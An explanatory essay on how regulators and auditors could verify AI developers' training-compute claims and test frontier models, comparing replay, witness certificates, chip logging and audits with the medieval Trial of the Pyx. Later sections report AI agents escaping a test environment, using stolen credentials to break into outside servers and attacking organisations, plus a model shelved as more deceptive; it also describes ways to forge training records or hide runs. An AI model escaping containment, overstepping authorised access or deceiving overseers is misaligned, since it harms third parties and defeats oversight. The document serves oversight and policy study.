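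One European rule provides for companies that don't know how much compute trained a model. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a substitute threshold applies if the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knew this could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ before the duties applied, while one that didn't know could use only 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much. Having the original model's parameters on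 its own machines wouldn't help the second company find out the figure.

### Whether a strong model implies a minimum

A strong model takes a good deal of computation somewhere, so a high score should rule out very low claims, but the minimum is too loose to settle most disputes. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, and two years ago the least compute known to produce the same scores was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times as much. If algorithms have improved at a rate within the range Epoch found for 2014 to 2024, the same scores would now take between about 1 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer may well be telling the truth. The old minimum would have to be above 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 28 times the reported figure, to contradict the report even at the fastest rate in that range.

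Distillation makes the minimum even looser. Somebody must have used the compute, but it could have been another company training the teacher model, and the European rules exclude that company's compute from the student model's total.

Inferring compute from performance works best for a model that clearly outperforms all earlier ones. Such a model had no better model to learn from, so a claim that it took only 10²³ FLOP would be very hard to believe. Doubtful cases are more likely among models close to a threshold, and these may become common, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

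Hardware can set a much firmer upper limit on training compute. A company that had only 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days could not have performed more than about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at peak speed, and at the usual 30 to 50 per cent of peak it would have performed 4.6 to 7.7 × 10²⁴. The limit holds however good the model is, but an outsider would have to count the chips to know it.

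## Checking a training run from its records and its chips

A finished model doesn't show how much computation trained it, so anyone who doubts the developer's figure has to examine the training itself. Similarly, officers of the English mint put pennies in the two-key box during production, so the jury had evidence from the whole period and not just the master's account. For AI, the evidence could come from records that the developer saves during training and from the chips that run it.

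### Saving evidence during training

Each step of training uses one batch of text to make a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Developers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. Someone with two neighbouring checkpoints, the training program and the text used between them can repeat that part of the training and see whether the first checkpoint leads to the second.

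*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such replays to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. The method was intended for disputes over stolen models and for owners who pay strangers to do part of their training. The developer keeps regular checkpoints, the order of the data, hashes of the data and the training settings. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. The developer can withhold private data until a dispute arises, because the hashes prevent it from substituting other data later.

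The verifier first checks where the run started. Training normally starts from random numbers, and a statistical test can show whether the first checkpoint looks random in the right way. If the run started from an existing model, the developer must supply a record for that model too. The verifier then measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints and replays the stretches with the largest changes. Honest training tends to change the parameters in small steps, so an invented stretch is more likely to be among those with large changes.

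At 16 bits per parameter, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 terabytes. Saving fewer would take less space but make each replay longer. If a run of 100,000 steps has 1,000 checkpoints, each stretch between checkpoints is 100 steps long, and replaying ten stretches repeats 1 per cent of the training.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training record would take at least as much computation as honest training. That is a good deterrent to a thief who wants to avoid the work, but a much weaker one to a developer that has already trained the model and wants to mislead a regulator about how it was trained.

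### Tying the record to the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to catch developers willing to spend more on a false record than they spent on training. They called the problem proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the full training transcript. If the transcript is true, the verifier can also calculate the training compute from it, because it contains the parameter and token counts needed for the six-operations rule.

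The method limits the developer's choices before training starts. A program hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes to a number the developer picks, and hashes the result. A public program then uses this final hash to generate both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order. The developer therefore can't train the model first and then search efficiently for a more acceptable data set that fits the same checkpoints.

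The verifier can test whether the checkpoints fit the declared order because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. This advantage fades as training moves on to other text. The verifier takes a sample of text from each stretch of training and measures how well the nearby checkpoints predict it, compared with text that the developer kept out of training. The biggest improvement should come at the checkpoint that ends the stretch. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and more clearly in a published model with a billion.

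With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, these tests take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training. This figure covers about four tests of each sampled item, assuming that running a model on some text takes a third as much computation as training on it. It excludes replay. The GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps and a checkpoint every 1,000, so replaying the steps between one checkpoint and the next would have added another 5.6 per cent.

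A verifier needs replay to check a compute figure. The prediction test exposes developers that declare text they never used, and in the experiments it worked even when only 5 per cent of the declared text had been left out of training. But a developer trying to stay under a legal threshold would leave text out of the transcript, and the verifier can't test text it has never seen. Replay can reveal the omission, because training on the declared text alone won't reproduce the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to a stretch of training, 50 per cent more of the same kind in one trial and 5 per cent of a different kind in another. Replay detected both additions. The parameters had also moved unusually far in those stretches, which would have shown a verifier where to look.

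The method can miss a modest amount of extra text confined to a few stretches of the training run. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash in advance the answers a model will produce during training. This is a serious gap for reasoning models. The verifier also receives the developer's most valuable secrets, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

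### How much error to forgive

Even when the developer is honest, replaying the training rarely gives the exact recorded result, because rounding depends on the order in which the chips add the numbers. The verifier therefore has to allow some error, much as the crown allowed the mint master a margin called the remedy. A dishonest developer can try to keep false records within the allowed error, and false records have passed some early schemes.

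Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much error a verifier needs to allow. They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the recorded steps ten times. They then measured the distance between the recorded and recomputed parameters, treating each set as a point in space. For a small image model, the largest distance was about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one.

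They then made false records using published methods. At the usual precision, records that replaced a whole batch of data had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. A verifier who had measured the honest error first would have rejected them easily. The gap shrank to about 100 times with bfloat16, a coarser number format common in large training runs, and sometimes disappeared when the false record replaced only one item in a batch. Replacing one item could matter a great deal to an author whose book was left out of the record, but it matters little for training compute, because swapping one document for another of similar length leaves the number of operations almost unchanged.

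Setting the tolerance is still hard without the right hardware. With software settings that fix the order of additions, Suliman and colleagues got no error on the same card, but about 10⁻⁶ between cards. A verifier who measured 10⁻⁸ on one type of card and set that as the limit would reject an honest developer who had used the other type. Verifiers therefore need to test on the kind of chip the developer used, which may be expensive or not for sale.

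### A witness to every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) collect evidence at every training step instead of every thousand. A program running alongside training writes a certificate, called a witness, which someone with much less computing power can check afterwards. They wanted researchers to be able to trust one another's results, but the certificate would also support a claim about training compute, because it commits the developer to a number of steps and to the data used in each.

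Saving every parameter at every step would take far too much space, so the program calculates a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers that depends on all the parameters. Suppose a model had only two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its sketch was 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. Changing either parameter alone would change the sketch. To keep the sketch the same, a cheat would have to change both in the right proportion, for example by raising *a* by 4 and lowering *b* by 3.

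Real sketches combine each row of a table of parameters in several ways. If the program takes 20 combinations of a row of 2,000 numbers, someone who wants to change the row without changing any of the combinations must alter at least 21 numbers. Altering 20 or fewer would mean satisfying 20 independent equations with at most 20 unknowns, and the only solution is no change at all. The more numbers they alter, the more likely a spot check of single values is to find an altered one.

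Before each step, the program records the sketch, a hash of the batch of text, and a hash of the optimiser state (the running averages used to set how far each parameter moves). After the step, it records the new sketch and optimiser hash, and only then uses a secret key and the records so far to determine whether to replay the step. The developer can't predict which steps will be replayed, so it can't behave honestly only on those. To replay a step, the program reruns the declared training code on the same inputs and compares the results. It also measures the size of that code, because a developer could otherwise hide data there.

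The program links the records in a chain. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and a signature from a key that the program uses only once, so anyone who edits or removes a record breaks the chain. The verifier also registers a single-use number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so that a developer can't keep restarting until the random checks happen to miss its false steps. At the end, the verifier calculates the sketch of the finished model's file and checks that it appears in the chain, which ties the certificate to that model.

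Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes, and they set an upper limit on a dishonest run's chance of passing. In the worst case, that limit is very loose. For example, a cheat might alter only 21 of 2 billion parameters and leave the sketch and the optimiser state correct. If the program replays 1 per cent of steps and then compares one parameter at random, its chance of catching the change is about one in 10 billion per step. But undeclared training changes nearly all the parameters, and usually the optimiser state too, which a replay compares in full, so the chance of catching such a false step is close to the chance of replaying it.

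Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1 per cent of steps. They secretly swapped, added and removed training text, and the system caught these changes almost exactly as often as their theory predicted. They also tried to change a model's answers while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch revealed every attempt they reported. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to 107 days. The test used two chips, and the overhead could be quite different on the thousands of chips used to train the largest models.

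All of this depends on the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's machine, in a scrambled form meant to keep the developer from reading its keys or altering it. Liu and Sharma assume nobody can forge its output, but it has not had a full professional security audit. They gave an AI agent eight hours to make a false certificate. It failed, which is mildly reassuring, but a company facing a large fine could try for much longer.

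Cryptographic proofs could make this assumption unnecessary, but they are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each step for a 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly two hours.

### How many steps to replay

Suppose the program replays 3 per cent of steps, and 100 steps in the record are false. The chance that it misses a particular false step is 0.97, and the chance that it misses all of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The table gives the chance of catching at least one in other cases, assuming that a replay always reveals a false step.

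| False steps | 1% replayed | 3% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures do not depend on the length of the run. Replaying 3 per cent of the steps is as likely to catch one hundred false steps in a run of a million steps as in a run of 10,000, although the longer run takes a hundred times as much computation to check.

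A developer that greatly understates its compute will usually need to falsify many more steps than this. Suppose it trains for 200,000 steps but records each pair as one step to halve its reported compute. All 100,000 records are false, and replaying only one in 10,000 of them would almost certainly catch it.

Random replay is much weaker if all the undeclared training falls within a single record. Only one step is then false, and a 3 per cent replay rate would catch it 3 per cent of the time, however much training it contained. Jia and colleagues' rule of replaying the largest changes would help, because thousands of hidden steps would normally move the parameters much further than one. A verifier could sensibly use both rules. Liu and Sharma's system also sends its records to the verifier during training, so a gap of several weeks between two of them would look suspicious.

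### Runs that the developer leaves out

A true certificate for one training run contains no information about other runs. A developer could produce a flawless record of a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train without disclosing a larger one it trained on the same chips.

The mint's sealed box had the same weakness. If the master struck extra coins and put no sample pennies from them in the box, the jury could not discover the extra coins by examining it. To detect them, the crown needed a separate count of the silver entering the mint, or an official who watched the work.

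For AI, the separate count would cover chips and the time they worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes this as compute accounting. The verifier adds up all the work a developer has declared and compares the total with the work its chips did.

Suppose a site runs 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. The developer declares 1 million chip-days for training, 550,000 for answering customers and 150,000 when chips were idle or under repair. That leaves 100,000 unexplained. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could supply about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could therefore hide a run more than a third the size of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in less than 6 per cent of the site's capacity.

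A developer can also hide a run behind declared figures that add up. If its training code ran at 40 per cent of peak speed but it declared 36, it could finish the declared training in 900,000 chip-days and use the other 100,000 for something else. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how fast such code should run on those machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They propose measuring the chips' total activity with power meters and other sensors, and repeating samples of the declared work on separate computers that both sides trust. They also suggest network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some of this equipment to existing data centres, but would first have to design the parts that don't exist and make them hard to tamper with.

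A rougher kind of accounting is possible today if the developer rents its chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use and judged that regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records. These records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the cloud company keeps them rather than the developer. But they don't cover chips the developer owns, and one cloud company can't see what its customer rents from another. Power meters cover both cases, though power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

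### Receipts signed by chips

The chips could also record their own work. Shavit (2023) proposed an early version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause at random moments, copy the model parameters in the chip's memory to storage, and keep a hash of the copy. The developer would later have to show the inspector a transcript of the training that produced those parameters. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load a different model just before each copy.

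This resembles taking pennies for the box, except that the firmware would choose its samples without the developer's help, whereas the master could handle the pennies. The copy is only a clue to what the chip was doing. To work out the training compute, an inspector also needs a transcript that passes a replay check.

The inspector can examine a sample of the chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses twice that. Copies from the first half of the run don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the second half would occupy about 3,860 chips for 30 days. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have made at least one. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.7 per cent chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 62 chips gives a 90 per cent chance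 of finding at least one that does. Repeating this every month would take about 750 chip inspections a year.

For each chip, the inspector would check the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. Developers may not want strangers in their data centres, so Shavit suggests they could remove the storage and send the chips to a neutral site.

The inspector would still have to trust the firmware's author, normally the chipmaker, not to help a customer switch off the log. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also found no reliable way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme could then show only that no forbidden training had taken place on the chips it monitored.

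*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the record-keeping in a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor would have access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and could sign receipts for the work. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their receipts into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key.

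The design would be public, so rival companies or governments could examine it. They would still have to trust that the factory had followed it and that nobody had altered the devices on the way to the data centre. The complete device doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

Some of the hardware needed for these checks is already on sale. Ansari notes that H100 chips count the operations they perform, but the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so they are weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. The chips can also sign a statement about the software they are running, but Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, this did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, which rules out every large training run. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need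 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would then take four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work had started in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and early 2034.

The table compares the methods. All of them also depend on the developer, or a law, giving the verifier access.

| Method | What exists | What is only designed or still missing | Whom the verifier must trust |
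|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a transcript (Choi and colleagues) | Software tested on models with up to 1 billion parameters | Coverage of reinforcement learning; a way to protect secrets | The people who built and run the replay computers |
| Step-by-step certificate (Liu and Sharma) | Software tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters | Tests on the largest runs; a full security audit | The makers of the signing program, and its resistance to forgery |
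| Compute accounting (Baker and colleagues) | Billing records and power meters | Secure sensors and taps; good estimates of honest speed | Cloud companies, and whoever installs the sensors |
| Copies made by chips (Shavit) | Chips that accept only signed firmware | Firmware that logs parameters at random | The chipmaker |
| Guarantee processor (Petrie and colleagues) | Some security features on current chips | The sealed device and its software | The device's factories and shippers |

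Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, since it needs no new technology. Inspectors could count chips and check serial numbers, which would put an upper limit on how much computing a site could do. But until chips keep secure logs, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's account of what the chips had been doing.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for that part. If every known data centre had perfect meters, a developer with something to hide would train its model somewhere else.

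Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, so that an inspector could ask any owner to produce a particular one. This is plausible because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen did in 2023, and thinks a registry could be ready fairly soon. The registry would be less useful for chips that companies sold before it started, since their first owners may have resold them.

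The larger a training run, the more easily an outsider could spot a hidden site from its power use or heat. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 90 days on about 3,200 H100 chips, drawing about 4.4 megawatts. Spread over a year, it would need only about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings use. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips and 44 megawatts. Such searches are therefore more promising for the thresholds in California and New York than for the lower European one.

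Developers may not need to put all the chips in one place, either. Ansari mentions start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, but if the methods improve, a search for one large building could miss a run spread over 50 small ones.

A large project is harder to hide from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues propose interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, alongside the work of intelligence agencies. These methods need no new hardware. How well they work depends on how many people know about the run, whether those people are willing to talk, and whether those who aren't can lie convincingly.

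## Who does the testing and who answers for a false label

Outsiders can replay a training run or inspect a data centre only with the developer's permission or a legal right of access. Somebody also has to choose what to test, keep the standard, pay for the work and punish a false label. The English crown divided these jobs between the Mint and London's goldsmiths, who had reasons to distrust each other.

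### The goldsmiths and their interests

At the Trial of the Pyx, the Mint's officers set aside the sample by a fixed rule, goldsmiths tested it, and the mint master answered for the result. The goldsmiths had the right skills but weren't neutral, because they took their own gold to the Mint for coining. They also made the trial plates, and after the faulty plate of 1707, Newton complained that they could shift the standard whenever they made a new plate.

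Some jurors may also have lacked the necessary skills. In *Of the assaying of Gold & Silver*, Newton asked that the juries making the trial plates consist of practised refiners and assayers and not "abound with shopkeepers, wiredrawers" and gilders.

From 1478 the Goldsmiths' Company employed a salaried assayer at its hall to test its members' wares. *A place of great trust* (Kilburn-Toppin, 2019) describes the assayer's oath, which required a true written account of every piece, free of favour or ill will. In the 1560s Richard Rogers held this post and a prominent position at the Mint. The company's assayer was supposed to check the Mint's assayer at the Trial of the Pyx, so critics called Rogers "his owne judge". The company dismissed him in 1567 after several disputes, and he kept its weights and tools until it settled with him.

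Sixty years later, John Reynolds was working for both institutions again. In 1629 thirteen working goldsmiths accused him of passing plate for his friends and having better plate from men he disliked broken. Reynolds replied that his oath bound his conscience and that he was as skilled as any of his predecessors. Most of the charges concerned his motives, which nobody could measure. But the goldsmiths also said that some of the plate he broke had later proved to be up to standard, which a second assay could test.

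The company presumably tolerated these double appointments because few people could do the work. At the Trial of the Pyx, the master watched the assays, which gave some protection against a biased tester.

### Testing before marking

The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office still tests jewellery and silverware before applying the hallmark. A maker sends in a packet of articles with a note of their claimed fineness. The office counts and weighs them, checks that they are all the same metal, and assays a sample. The office says it has handled over 67,000 packets a year, containing more than 3 million articles, or about 45 per packet.

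If a sample fails, the office tests again. After a second failure, it usually marks the articles at a lower standard, and as a last resort it can destroy them. A maker could therefore sell a falsely marked ring only by forging the mark or corrupting the office.

The Mint stamped each batch of coins and put all but a sample into circulation before an independent jury tested that sample. If the jury found a shortfall, the master could pay the king, but nobody could recall the coins already in circulation.

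Hallmarking works partly because a ring's fineness doesn't change after the assay office marks it. A developer can alter an AI model the day after a test, so a hallmark for AI would have to identify the exact version tested and include an expiry date for the result.

### Who tests AI models now

Developers write their own labels, and outside testing has mostly been voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the practice as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few saw models early or received more information, usually under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence when these evaluators tested, what they covered and what they published. Some developers' reports did not name the evaluators. Most tests were done only once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards.

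Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release, in a few cases with access to internal documents and the models' written reasoning, and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed each other's systems. Rivals have the skill to do this well and a motive to find faults, though two companies that test each other might both prefer to be lenient.

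In most of this work the developer chooses what the evaluator sees. A large developer has many models, including early versions for business partners, versions customized for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find the best-known model well controlled while a riskier one goes untested. A mint master would have had the same advantage if he had been allowed to fill the pyx with coins from his best batch of metal.

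### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
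| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including all models and training data | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
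| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible, and their dates for reaching them assume that serious investment begins soon. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4, which relies on chips that can produce proof of the computations they have run. Judging by Ansari's figures, secure meters would probably not be in wide use before late 2031.

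The three claims on a model label need different levels of audit. An AAL-1 audit can support a claim that a model is able to do something. At AAL-2, auditors would also check whether the public service runs the model they examined. Claims about training compute would mostly require AAL-3, because auditors at the lower levels would probably have to take the developer's figures on trust.

Audits at the first two levels are much better at finding mistakes than lies. A fire assay detected both equally well, since a penny with too little silver gave the same result whether the mint master had made a mistake or stolen the silver. AI auditors depend on documents and demonstrations that the developer supplies, so ruling out fraud takes far more work than finding an error.

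Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, and that would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason to have someone else decide how much auditing to require, though it doesn't make the contributors' account of current testing wrong. Goldsmiths had a similar interest in how the crown tested coins.

### Deep access and trade secrets

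Evaluators have good technical reasons to want more access than a customer has. One is to detect sandbagging. They may also need a version of the model without safety filters to find out the worst it could do.

Developers also have good reasons to refuse. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model without safeguards, and a published description of those safeguards could help people get past them. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Privacy law and export controls restrict what developers can share, and an auditor who works for several rivals might leak one company's methods to another.

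London's goldsmiths had a similar dispute about their own assay office. Kilburn-Toppin describes company rules of 1478 that punished anyone who revealed the secrets of the craft. In 1560 the wardens reprimanded an assay worker, John Kirk, for offering to teach some gentlemen how to make assays, and he answered that he would do it again for money. In 1601 the company banned people from the terrace while the assayer was working, because they could watch him from there. The company thought privacy helped keep the tests impartial, but goldsmiths who couldn't see how the assayer had judged their plate complained repeatedly.

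Developers can give auditors deep access to a model without handing over a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and that only some members of a team see the most sensitive material. Secure hardware could also keep the parameters hidden from the tester and the test questions hidden from the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

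Secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to publish a model's parameters, but a much weaker reason not to admit a few vetted people to the building. Each extra person adds some risk, but the developer already accepts that risk for its own staff. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

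An evaluator with permission to investigate still depends on what the company's staff will say. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

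OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2 October 2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

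The researchers disagree. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

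The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have sent something he shouldn't have, and OpenAI could have had a real rule and enforced it too harshly. Outsiders can't tell what happened, because OpenAI has not said what information it meant. Whatever happened, other employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. A written agreement on what staff may tell the evaluator, made before the investigation starts, would reduce that problem and protect the company's secrets.

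### A model that failed its developer's own tests

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that internal tests had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

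Developers have reasons to go ahead with a planned release, so this is decent evidence that a developer's own tests can stop it from releasing a model. The Mint's officers likewise assayed coins before delivery. But OpenAI sets its own standard and could lower it, and outsiders don't know how many doubtful models have passed. Its monitoring also missed an important connection that summer. Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

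When a developer shelves a model, the developer's staff may still be able to use it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and that auditors might not know about them. Customers can't query a model that isn't on sale, and outside evaluators invited to test new products may never see it.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers to overcome a developer's refusal to share a model. The Commission has had them since 2 August 2026, when it began to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Before then, it depended on developers to share models voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic, IAPP reported, was under pressure to share Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests from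 the EU.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for a model's parameters, its source code and the machines that run it, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission does, which would help keep the test questions out of later training data.

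The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract doesn't automatically exclude them. Developers can object to an expert who isn't independent. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts. It pays them for work its AI Office requests, under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex. Staff who know of a violation can report it through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

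A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission can also fine a company just for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers, according to the lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted in The Next Web. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

The first test of these powers concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open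 that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January, and that the Commission says it has only asked for information and is studying the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale, or on what the developer had to do before selling it.

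The exemption is reasonable for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, but these agents attacked organisations outside the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand every parameter of a model on public sale but might not be entitled to examine a more capable one that the developer used only for research.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable power. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the institute tested models before release by agreement with developers, and that no law required developers to take part. A developer could therefore end the arrangement if it disliked the results.

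In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. Taylor, who set it up, says its first team lacked both the money and the access to work inside the leading companies, and that this was still a problem in August 2026. Executive Order 14409 defines "covered frontier models" by a classified test of hacking ability. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train for it, but also prevents outsiders from judging the standard. Medieval subjects had a similar problem when a ruler told only the mint master how much silver a coin should contain.

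Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured, and wants the government to publish tests that anyone can inspect. Taylor now runs an AI company that might gain if federal agencies bought only systems with verified results, as the article recommends. The objection is still good, because under a voluntary scheme the developer would choose the sample as well as pay the tester.

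### Who pays and who is punished

The table compares the main arrangements.

| | Trial of the Pyx, about 1700 | Hallmarking | Voluntary AI testing | EU evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to test | Mint officers, by a fixed rule | The assay office | Mostly the developer | The Commission |
| Who tests | A jury of goldsmiths | The assay office | Evaluators the developer admits | The Commission or its experts |
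| Who keeps the standard | The crown, with plates made by goldsmiths | The law | Often the developer | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| Who answers for a failure | The mint master | The maker, who gets a lower mark or none | Often nobody | The developer |

A test can be sound even when the party under test pays for it. The sheriff paid the Exchequer's melter but couldn't choose a different one next time. An AI developer that pays for an audit can usually hire a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the developer to pay.

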